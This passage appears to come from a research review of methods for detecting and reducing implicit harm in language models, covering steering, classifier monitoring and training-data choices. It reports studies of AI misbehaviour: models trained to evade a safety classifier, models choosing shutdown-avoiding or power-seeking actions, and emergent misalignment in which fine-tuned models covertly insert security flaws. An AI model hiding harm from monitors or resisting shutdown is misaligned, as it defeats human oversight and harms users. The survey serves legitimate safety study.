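If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the word's probability by e^(λΔ), where λ sets how strong the reduction is. It leaves other words alone and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The dads' cakes were", and the announcement raises the probability of "inedible" from 0.2 to 0.3. Then Δ is −0.1, and with λ = 10 the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.07 before rescaling.

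It may seem simpler to announce that the text is *not* hateful. But as Schick and colleagues point out, nobody says that a text isn't racist unless someone might think it is. Readers would therefore expect something connected with race, and a model that has learned from human writing probably would too. (This is Grice's maxim of relevance at work.)

On 1,225 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, the strongest setting cut the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic from 61.1% to 29.5%. Crowdworkers who judged the continuations of 100 openings found a similar drop, from 39.0% to 19.7%, so the improvement wasn't an artefact of Perspective. But the crowdworkers did not separate open from implied harm. Banning 403 words worked about as well as the mildest setting, which suggests that much of the measured toxicity was bad language.

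Another test, closer to implicit harm, uses pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, with one more stereotypical than the other. An unbiased model would rate the stereotypical sentence as more likely in half the pairs. Self-debiasing lowered RoBERTa's figure from 65.5% to 58.8%, but all three tested models got worse on sexual orientation. The test only measures which sentences a model rates as more likely, so it doesn't show whether self-debiasing changes what the model writes.

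Self-debiasing also has to assess each word before the model has written the rest of the sentence. This makes hints harder to catch, because the word "plates" seems harmless until a reader has seen the whole message and knows who usually bakes.

### Reviewing a draft

Newer methods let the model write some text before judging it. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) had models stop every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compare the probabilities that the text so far was "harmful" or "harmless". If "harmful" was more likely, the model went back to the last point where the text had passed the check and wrote a new continuation. The share of successful attacks fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

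These are large improvements, but the attacks asked for openly harmful material, such as advice on stealing from a shop, so the topic alone gave the model a strong clue. The topic doesn't help with a veiled insult in a message about a cake sale, and GPT-3.5-turbo's failures to recognise its own veiled replies as harmful suggest that self-review would work less well in such cases.

A model can also revise a finished answer. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave Zephyr-7B, a small open model, a general instruction to make its answer more moral. Toxicity fell, then levelled off within six rounds on average. A single immoral instruction partway through immediately pushed the model's internal state back towards toxicity, so the earlier rounds had made no lasting change.

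*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) proposes that self-correction is superficial because the model finds a shortcut to a more acceptable answer while the immorality in its internal states remains. If so, the model might replace rude words with polite ones but keep the insult. A study of self-review could check for this by asking readers whether the revised text still demeans anyone.

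Self-review may also help some groups more than others. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) described an imaginary person to four small models by race, religion, weight and nine other traits, and measured how pleasant the models' internal representation of the word "person" was. They then told the models to make sure their understanding was unbiased. The variance in pleasantness between descriptions fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, which means the typical spread fell by about half to two thirds.

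The same study found that bias grew for some categories in every model. This may be partly due to how the study measured bias in a single category, which was to divide the gap between two groups by the overall spread. If the gap shrinks more slowly than the spread, the measure rises. The study also measured only bias inside the model, so its results can't show whether anyone would find an insult in the model's replies.

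Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate the same action or essay as less harmful when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier turn. Simply telling a model that it wrote the text had little effect. Most of the tests involved code and the use of software tools, but a cautious developer would still have the model review a reply in a fresh conversation, as if a user had pasted it in.

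### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used models trained for the purpose instead of the main model's own judgement. They trained one small model, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that people had marked as toxic, and another, the expert, on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments. As the main model writes, all three score every candidate for the next word. These raw scores are called logits, and DExperts combines them as follows:

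P(next word) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the main model's score, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Equivalently, the method multiplies the main model's probability for each word by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities, and rescales. A word becomes much less likely if its probability is much higher under the anti-expert than under the expert.

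The table shows this calculation for two pairs of candidate words, using invented scores and α = 2, the value used in the original toxicity experiments.

| Text so far | Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dads' cakes are" | rubbish | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 73% | 2% |
| | popular | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% | 98% |
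| "Perhaps the dads could bring the" | plates | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 73% | 73% |
| | cakes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 27% | 27% |

For "rubbish", the combined score is 2.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 3.0) = −2.0, so the word becomes very unlikely. In the second pair, the two small models give each word the same score, so their scores cancel out and the veiled insult is as likely as before. An anti-expert can only steer the main model away from patterns it learned from the toxic comments it was trained on.

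Liu and colleagues argue that an anti-expert picks up subtle signals. In their example, a man's advances have been rejected and the sentence breaks off after "he grabbed". The anti-expert favours "her" as the next word, which is harmless alone but points to violence in this context. However, they describe the anti-expert as a model of "overt toxicity", and they did not test implicit harm separately.

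In the main DExperts experiment, GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 harmless sentence openings 25 times each. For 52% of the openings, at least one continuation scored as toxic on Perspective. DExperts reduced this to 12.8%, compared with 21.7% for the best existing method tested. Writing with the non-toxic expert alone left the figure at 46.4%, so the contrast with toxic text was essential. An anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the best existing method.

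Crowdworkers also compared pairs of continuations for 120 openings. They rated the DExperts version less toxic than plain GPT-2's about ten percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic. Most single continuations are harmless with or without DExperts, so raters often had no difference in toxicity to judge, which helps explain why this gap is much smaller than the drop from 52% to 12.8%.

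### The replication on explicit and implicit toxicity

In May 2026, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with GPT-2 Small and one continuation per opening. Without DExperts, 4.2% of continuations had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. With DExperts, none did. (The 4.2% is compatible with the much higher original figure. If every continuation had a 4.2% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, at least one in 25 would be toxic about 66% of the time.)

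Surana and colleagues then ran DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen. This time 1.5% of the continuations scored as toxic, and they interpret the difference as a robustness gap between explicit and implicit toxicity.

The experiment doesn't establish that gap. The researchers report no run of plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so 1.5% could be a large improvement or none at all. The continuations could also run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which left more room for toxic text. The researchers also describe all of ToxiGen as implicitly toxic, although Hartvigsen and colleagues built about half of it to be harmless.

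DExperts made text generation about ten times slower, raising the average time from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. On ToxiGen the average was 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the prompts. But DExperts does the same work for every token, so 50% more tokens would alone raise the average from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds.

### Steering a model's activations

A language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activations. Many traits, such as formality and toxicity, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists, and shifting the numbers along one of these directions makes the output show more of that trait. Activation steering does this while the model writes. Telling a model to behave better may have a similar effect, since *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)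 reports that self-correction prompts also shift hidden states along interpretable directions.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, looked for a small set of toxic directions, or subspace:

1. They had the model continue 2,000 openings that tend to produce toxic text, and scored the results with a classifier.
2. They removed one token at a time. If the score dropped enough, they labelled that token toxic.
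3. For each toxic token, they calculated which small changes to the final hidden state would most affect its probability.
4. They extracted the few directions that these changes had most in common.
5. During writing, they subtracted part of the hidden state's component along those directions.

The last step is

h′ = h − βPh

where h is the hidden state, Ph is its component in the toxic subspace, and β is the strength. With only two numbers, h = (3, 4), a toxic direction along the first, and β = 0.5, the steered state is (1.5, 4). The second number doesn't change, which is why steering can leave other abilities largely intact.

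The table compares this method with two earlier ones that also target toxic patterns inside a model. Toxicity is the average score in per cent, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Mistral-7B: toxicity | Mistral-7B: perplexity | GPT-J-6B: toxicity | GPT-2 Medium: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 7.7 | 50.9 | 54.3 |
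| Subspace steering | 31.4 | 9.2 | 36.2 | 53.9 |
| DETOX | 34.8 | 8.9 | 42.3 | 24.5 |
| EigenShift | 34.6 | 11.6 | 44.8 | 54.9 |

Steering worked best on the two larger models and hardly at all on GPT-2 Medium. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models represent too little for steering to work, but DETOX more than halved toxicity on the same small model, so size can't fully explain the result. Mistral's average accuracy on seven tests of language understanding and reasoning stayed at about 70%. Steering only when a classifier predicted toxicity gave better toxicity (28.6) and perplexity (8.6).

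The scores come from Detoxify, an automatic classifier, and a different classifier had already chosen the toxic tokens. Both classifiers can miss implicit harm. If a veiled insult starts with a low score, deleting a word can't lower the score much, so the method learns nothing from the insult.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The prompt breaks off as the speaker says they are starting to think a woman is "full". Without steering, Mistral finishes the phrase with a swear word. With steering, it writes "of it" and goes on to mock so-called experts. The toxicity score falls from 0.93 to 0.0006, although both versions accuse the woman of talking nonsense.

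### Monitoring hidden states for implicit harm

*AERIC* (2026) presents a system that reads hidden states without changing them, and tests it directly on implicit harm. A separate classifier has to process the text again, whereas AERIC uses numbers that the chatbot has already calculated. At each token it combines three scores:

risk = hazard − α × support + β × drift

The hazard score estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. The support score estimates whether the reply is safe and helpful, so that an emotional but kind answer doesn't raise an alarm. The drift score measures how far the reply has moved towards unsafe answers to the same kind of prompt. AERIC then smooths the result by adding 30% of the new value to 70% of the previous one, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

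The researchers trained the hazard score on openly harmful text. They tested the system on DiaSafety (1,094 chatbot replies) and Harmful Advice (550 pieces of advice), two labelled collections in which the harm is often implicit. The table gives the AUC (random guessing scores 0.5) with 95% confidence intervals.

| System | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Qwen3-8B | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) |
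| AERIC, reading Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 (0.659–0.712) | 0.678 (0.657–0.701) |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 (0.456–0.524) | 0.371 (0.317–0.426) |

This is useful evidence that knowledge of open harm carries over to implicit harm. However, AERIC's lead over the best alternative is small, and the intervals overlap. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because all the systems judged the same texts, but a text-by-text comparison would be more convincing. AERIC has a clearer advantage in speed. It slowed text generation by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard.

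On Harmful Advice, the hazard score alone reached an AUC of 0.687. Adding the support score raised it to 0.843, and adding drift raised it further. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising good answers.

AERIC's second test used openly harmful requests. Within 64 tokens, AERIC flagged 64% of one set of answers from Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3Guard flagged 11%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers set AERIC's threshold so that it could flag up to 10% of safe texts in a separate sample, but left the other systems at their usual settings.

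AERIC flags a reply but doesn't rewrite it or decide whether to stop it. An AUC of about 0.71 on DiaSafety would also mean many false alarms wherever harmful replies are rare. Some of the harm in these collections doesn't depend on a hidden message. For example, bad medical advice in a friendly tone is dangerous because someone may follow it.

### Scoring safety with classifiers that miss implicit harm

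The replication of DExperts relied on Perspective alone to judge implicit toxicity, although Perspective had missed most of it in the tests by Wen and colleagues. If q is the share of texts that a classifier flags, r its recall and f its false-alarm rate, the true share of harmful texts is

t = (q − f) / (r − f)

The replication found q = 1.5% on ToxiGen prompts. The true share depends heavily on the assumptions. The table uses Perspective's recall in those earlier tests, 27.7% on ToxiGen statements and 3.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo's veiled replies:

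| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | True share of harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| 27.7% | 1% | 2% |
| 27.7% | 0% | 5% |
| 3.3% | 1% | 22% |
| 3.3% | 0% | 45% |

The lower values are more plausible, because GPT-2 Small writes poorly and nobody had prompted it for hints. But "98.5% safe" means only that Perspective passed 98.5% of the texts.

A flawed classifier can still measure improvement if steering doesn't change the mix of harms in the output, because it makes the same mistakes before and after. If the mix changes, the measurement can mislead. Suppose a chatbot's replies include 100 openly harmful and 100 implicitly harmful ones, and a classifier catches 90% of the open ones and 20% of the implicit ones, flagging 110 in total. If steering removes 90 of the open ones and none of the implicit ones, the classifier flags 29. Measured harm has fallen by 74%, but actual harm has fallen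 by only 45%. If half of the 90 had turned into veiled insults instead of disappearing, measured harm would still fall by about 65%, but actual harm would fall by only 22.5%.

The table lists who or what judged the output in the main tests.

| Test | Judge | Implicit harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing (2021) | Perspective, and crowdworkers for 100 openings | Not measured separately, apart from preferences between stereotypical sentences |
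| Self-reflection on social groups (2026) | A measure of internal states | Bias only |
| DExperts (2021) | Perspective, and crowdworkers for 120 openings | Not measured separately |
| DExperts replication (2026) | Perspective | Tested, with a classifier that misses most of it |
| Subspace steering (2026) | Detoxify | Not measured separately |
| AERIC (2026) | Existing labels on the test texts | Tested, but for detection only |

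None of these tests shows whether steering reduces implicit harm in a chatbot's replies as human readers judge them. Most of the models were also small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be much better at reviewing the hints in their own replies.

The risk is greater when a method uses a classifier's score as its target. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that a polite reply without profanity can still be harmful, but it measures harm with OpenAI's Moderation service and tries to minimise the service's highest category score. A reply can get a lower score by being less harmful or by hiding the harm better. Wen and colleagues deliberately rewarded hiding the harm when they trained LLaMA to evade a classifier, and a safety method could do the same by accident.

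Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the classifier first. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared Moderation, Perspective and three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, against human labels for 600 replies before choosing Moderation. Such a test shows how well a classifier detects hints only if the sample contains enough of them.

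To test steering directly, researchers could have people read a random sample of the replies that the classifier passed, together with the remarks they answer, without telling them which replies came from the steered model. The sample need not be large. If readers found nothing harmful in 300 such replies, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all passed replies were harmful by those readers' standards. The readers would need to include people who know the relevant codes, since others would miss a dogwhistle just as the classifier did.

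## What models gain and lose by learning from harmful text

The steering methods in the previous section all use knowledge of harm that some model learned from harmful text. Yet many developers remove such text before pretraining so that their models produce less of it. If removing it also makes the models worse at recognising harm, developers have to balance reducing harmful output against keeping the ability to recognise it.

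What a model gains or loses from harmful text depends largely on how it learns from it. The message about the dads and the paper plates might be on a web page in the pretraining data, where the model practises predicting each word. It might come with a tag marking it as harmful, or a note explaining why it mocks fathers. Or developers could reward the model for answering a parent's question with a similar remark. A model that learns to predict insults also learns to produce them. But predicting posts from a nasty forum mainly teaches the model what that forum is like, while being rewarded for insulting users teaches it to insult people as an assistant.

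### Filtering toxic text out of pretraining

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the training text. In one set of experiments, they used Perspective API to score the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and removed those above a chosen score. They then prompted each model and used Perspective to score its continuations. To measure how well the models identified toxicity, they trained each one further on labelled examples and tested it on four sets of hateful or offensive text, including ToxiGen.

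The changes in the table are averages relative to the unfiltered model. The last two columns give the AUC, multiplied by 100, for ToxiGen and for the harder of two test sets from DynaHate, a collection designed to trick classifiers.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity | ToxiGen | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | 91.4 | 85.7 |
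| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 90.2 | 75.6 |

A moderate filter seems worthwhile. Removing about a quarter of the text cut toxic output by 35% and reduced the model's ability to identify toxicity by less than 2%. The strictest filter reduced that ability considerably more, mostly on DynaHate. It also removed 39% of the text, so the model may have done worse partly because it had less to learn from.

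Results on ToxiGen, the test that comes closest to measuring implicit harm, hardly changed. Further training on ToxiGen's labelled statements may have made up for whatever the filter had removed. The filter also probably left most veiled insults in place, since Perspective misses so many of them. If so, the experiment can't show what a model would lose by never encountering implicit harm.

Removing the *least* toxic documents from the training data produced the model that was best at identifying toxicity on all four tests, and Longpre and colleagues recommend this for models that have to identify toxicity. A company could follow their advice for its moderation model and still remove toxic text from its chatbot's training data. That would be less attractive if the chatbot also has to check its own replies.

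Selecting well-written text doesn't avoid the problem. Filters that kept only documents resembling books and Wikipedia raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, because they scored high for both quality and toxicity. But they can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output.

### Adding text from a toxic forum

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge training text by how a model behaves after post-training or steering, since few people now use a model straight from pretraining. They suspected that adding toxic text to the pretraining data would give a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which developers could suppress with less damage to the model's other abilities.

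The idea starts from a shortage of space. A model represents more features (topics, tones, grammatical patterns and so on) than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a feature's direction, with length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

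Suppose a model has only two dimensions and three features: toxicity, cookery and sport. If their directions are 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5, and moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit along the cookery direction. If toxicity is instead at 0 degrees, cookery at 80 and sport at 100, toxicity's entanglement falls to 0.17, and steering the model away from toxicity disturbs the other two features much less. But cookery and sport now have an entanglement of 0.94 and are hard to tell apart.

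The researchers tested this on a tiny model with four internal dimensions, which had to represent 12 features of artificial sequences. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

which is 0.43 here. When some features were rare in the training data, their entanglement was higher than that of the rest. As they became more common it fell sharply, towards the others' average of about 0.8. So extra data made the rare features roughly as distinct as the others, which is a weaker result than making them unusually distinct.

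For the main experiment, the researchers pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, raising the share of toxic data from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and trained each version twice. As the share of 4chan grew, the models became better at judging whether ToxiGen statements were toxic when given only a few examples in the prompt and no further training. This supports the link that Longpre and colleagues found between toxic training text and the ability to identify toxicity.

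They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's activations. Each probe used one of the model's attention heads (the components that combine information from different words), and the training data was 8,960 ToxiGen statements that people had rated. The probes were slightly more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the one trained with none. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the number of heads with highly accurate probes, which are the useful ones for steering, grew more noticeably. Because ToxiGen contains few offensive words, this is modest evidence that text from an abusive forum helps a model represent implicit hate as well.

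An accurate probe shows that toxicity is easy to read along some direction in Olmo, but not how much that direction overlaps with others, so it isn't evidence of lower entanglement. The researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny model.

### Toxicity before and after steering

The researchers then compared the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. They tried a written instruction to be respectful, activation steering at three strengths, and two kinds of post-training. The two kinds were supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

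The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of ToxiGen prompts and of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings that tend to provoke toxic text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better throughout, and each cell gives the clean model's result first.

| Method | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
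| Written instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without steering or further training, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it much less toxic than the clean model, with almost no loss of language quality. Preference training also left it far less toxic than the clean model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its toxicity substantially too, but only to slightly below the clean model's level after the same training. Perhaps a model learns to avoid bad answers more easily when it represents the badness clearly, but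 the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Strong steering achieved an impressive score of 2.6, but it made the model much worse at ordinary English. The loss was 3.23 instead of 2.62, which means that perplexity rose from about 14 to 25.

A fairer comparison sets medium steering of the 4chan model against strong steering of the clean one, because these lead to about the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model then does much better on ToxiGen prompts, scoring 8.2 against 19.8 (lower is better), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 against 13.3. Its large advantage on ToxiGen may be partly because the researchers had also trained their probes on ToxiGen.

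At the medium and strong settings, steering raised the loss about twice as much in the 4chan model as in the clean one. This also fits poorly with the idea of a cleaner direction, because less overlap should mean less collateral damage. The same setting may have moved the 4chan model further, since it also removed more toxicity. Measuring entanglement in Olmo itself would help settle this.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's. The researchers advise developers to find the right amount by experiment, and don't present 10% as a general recipe.

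These findings may not hold for a modern chatbot. The models had a billion parameters and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. They scored between 31% and 33% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. All the toxic text came from one forum. The study used Perspective to score every continuation and did not separately measure implicit harm in the output.

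The benefit also disappears if somebody turns the steering off, and the model is then more toxic than one trained on clean text. A company can prevent this if it runs the model in its own chatbot, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much more success with filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models that lacked specialised knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they removed documents on the subject before pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter of their two filters used a list of technical terms and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. On one kind of test, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous subject, and their knowledge of other subjects did not suffer.

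The models also resisted learning the material even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This seems to contradict the results on toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues checked some models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than models trained on unfiltered text. They speculate that filtering can remove precise facts, such as a laboratory method, because these appear in only a few documents, but can't remove general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge.

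Some implicit harm depends on common knowledge. The remark about paper plates, for example, requires knowing about cakes and families, and no developer could filter that knowledge out. Other implicit harm depends on arbitrary codes, which are more like technical facts, so filtering could in principle keep a model from learning some dogwhistles.

Filtering out coded language would be difficult in practice. Technical terms in biology are distinctive enough to put on a list, but coded terms can be ordinary words, and a filter that removed every document containing "soy" would mostly remove harmless text such as recipes. A toxicity filter might remove the wrong documents, because an article that explains a code often quotes the hatred behind it and so scores as toxic, while a post that uses the code may pass. The model would then learn the coded phrase without the explanation.

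A user can also supply the information that the filter removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions on the dangerous subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The same would probably happen with codes, since Llama 3.3 could define most of one forum's in-group terms after reading ten posts. And if a chatbot never learned a code, it couldn't recognise that code in other people's messages.

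### Harmful text with a label or an explanation

Developers can instead keep the harmful text and label it. Li and colleagues compared their approach with two existing methods that attach a toxicity score or a short verbal label to the training text. After pretraining, the user asks for text with the non-toxic label. These labels helped, but not reliably. On ToxiGen prompts, the models trained with them scored 22.0 and 19.0, well below the 32.1 of the clean model with a written instruction. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 28.3 and 30.1, barely better than that model's 31.0.

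Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested fuller explanations by rewriting harmful documents to keep the useful information and explain why the behaviour was unsafe. They turned the worst documents into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs they also inserted a tag into harmful documents, so that the model learned to predict the tag when a text was turning harmful.

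They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, introducing this material at the start, after 20% or 60% of the training, or not at all. The models that never received it learned only from safe text. With ordinary text generation, these models were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that received the material partway through were the safest. The pattern was similar after post-training.

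When the researchers used the tags during generation, it worked best to have introduced them at the beginning of training instead. Their program wrote several continuations at once and discarded those for which the model most strongly predicted the harmful tag. Probes also separated safe from harmful text most clearly in models trained with the tags from the beginning, which fits the idea that early exposure to labelled harm gives a model a more usable representation of it.

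These results are evidence against the simplest argument for filtering, that a model can't do harm it has never read about. But they don't isolate the effect of harmful text, because the models trained only on safe text also lacked the explanations and refusals, either of which could account for the difference. Sam and colleagues mainly tested whether models complied with openly harmful requests, so their results may not apply to veiled insults.

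*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of text, writing about AI systems. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of this text, then gave them a choice between two actions, one of them bad but useful to an AI that wanted power or wished to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training. The second set of questions is the fairer test, because the researchers had generated training documents about scenarios similar to those in the first set.

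| Pretraining text | Similar to the added documents | No matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples mention the bad action too, since they describe an AI that considers it and decides against it. The model therefore learned about the harm together with a reason to reject it. (Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% doesn't show that the third model preferred bad actions.)

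After post-training, the model trained with added documents about bad behaviour surprisingly chose bad actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the first model may have been easier to correct, for the reasons that Li and colleagues give. But the result depended on the training schedule, and some versions that received such documents late in pretraining remained worse after post-training. Each version was also trained only once, because of the cost.

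These experiments are reasonable evidence for labelling or explaining harmful text instead of deleting it. But implicit harm is hard to label correctly. A classifier such as Perspective will label most veiled insults "harmless", and a model trained on those labels will learn that they are, which could easily be worse than having no labels. Good explanations of implicit meanings would probably have to come from people who know the coded language, or from much stronger models than the ones that labelled text in these studies.

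### Rewarding a model for harmful answers

The risks are greater when developers train a model to give harmful answers itself. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also became toxic and gave other harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

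A control experiment trained models on much the same kind of insecure code but presented it as educational. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The model trained without the educational framing probably learned to act like a malicious assistant, because such an assistant would slip security flaws into someone's program without telling them. Giving flawed code to a teacher who needs examples doesn't suggest malice.

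Work at OpenAI supports this reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activations before and after such training and found several patterns that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" pattern controlled the effect most strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, so the damage isn't necessarily permanent.

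This complicates the case for giving toxicity a clear internal direction, because careless fine-tuning may increase toxicity along the same direction that developers use to reduce it. Nobody in these studies tested whether models trained on more toxic text are more prone to emergent misalignment, and someone should before a company adopts the method.

Training on toxic language can also affect unrelated tasks, such as writing secure code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI-written code, reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on online comments. After training on toxic comments, the models produced code with 34% more vulnerabilities, although it worked as well as before. Harmless comments also increased vulnerabilities, but by less than half as much. So part of the damage came from fine-tuning on unrelated text of any kind, and toxicity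 made it worse.

Some researchers try to limit the harm by openly asking for the bad behaviour during training, much as the educational framing did. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies this to toxicity. The researchers trained Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a debating forum, with an instruction to be unpleasant. They hope the model will link the unpleasantness to the instruction and behave normally without it. The wording matters, as at least one version of the instruction did not work.

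This protection may be weaker than it appears on standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 after it was trained on insecure code with an instruction of this sort, which earlier work had found to reduce misalignment on those tests. The misalignment returned under other instructions, including some that didn't ask for anything bad and only resembled the training context. The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. A developer who trained a model on veiled insults in this way might therefore see nothing wrong until a user raised a similar subject.

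Ahuja and colleagues tested models on hints and allegories. They regard testing this ability as purely beneficial, but they advise developers not to train models to use subtext, citing emergent misalignment. They argue that such training could strengthen related abilities, such as deceiving people, hiding messages in ordinary text and getting past safety filters, and that the effects might spread further than intended.

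Their argument relies on analogy, because insecure code and openly toxic comments are not hints. Training a model on harmless allegories may well do no damage, but the advice is still sensible for harmful hints. Researchers could spot emergent misalignment because the models gave openly malicious answers. A model trained to insinuate might give equally malicious replies that a classifier and many readers would judge harmless.

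Developers also lose little by following the advice. They can improve a classifier with labelled replies that an existing model writes on request, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA, without rewarding any chatbot for veiled insults.

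## What safety measures do to the variety of outputs

Making a chatbot safer can reduce the variety of its output in two separate ways. Its answers may become more alike, so that a hundred parents who ask for a cake sale poster all get nearly the same one. Its answers may also leave people out. The hundred posters could differ a great deal and still never use African-American English (a dialect that many Black Americans speak), mention a Muslim family or suggest that the school sell fruit instead. Conversely, a chatbot could include everyone by replying in each user's own dialect, but still give them all the same idea.

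### Counting word sequences

The simplest measure of how much a set of answers differ is distinct-n:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

The table works it out for two sets of messages to parents, counting sequences only within a message.

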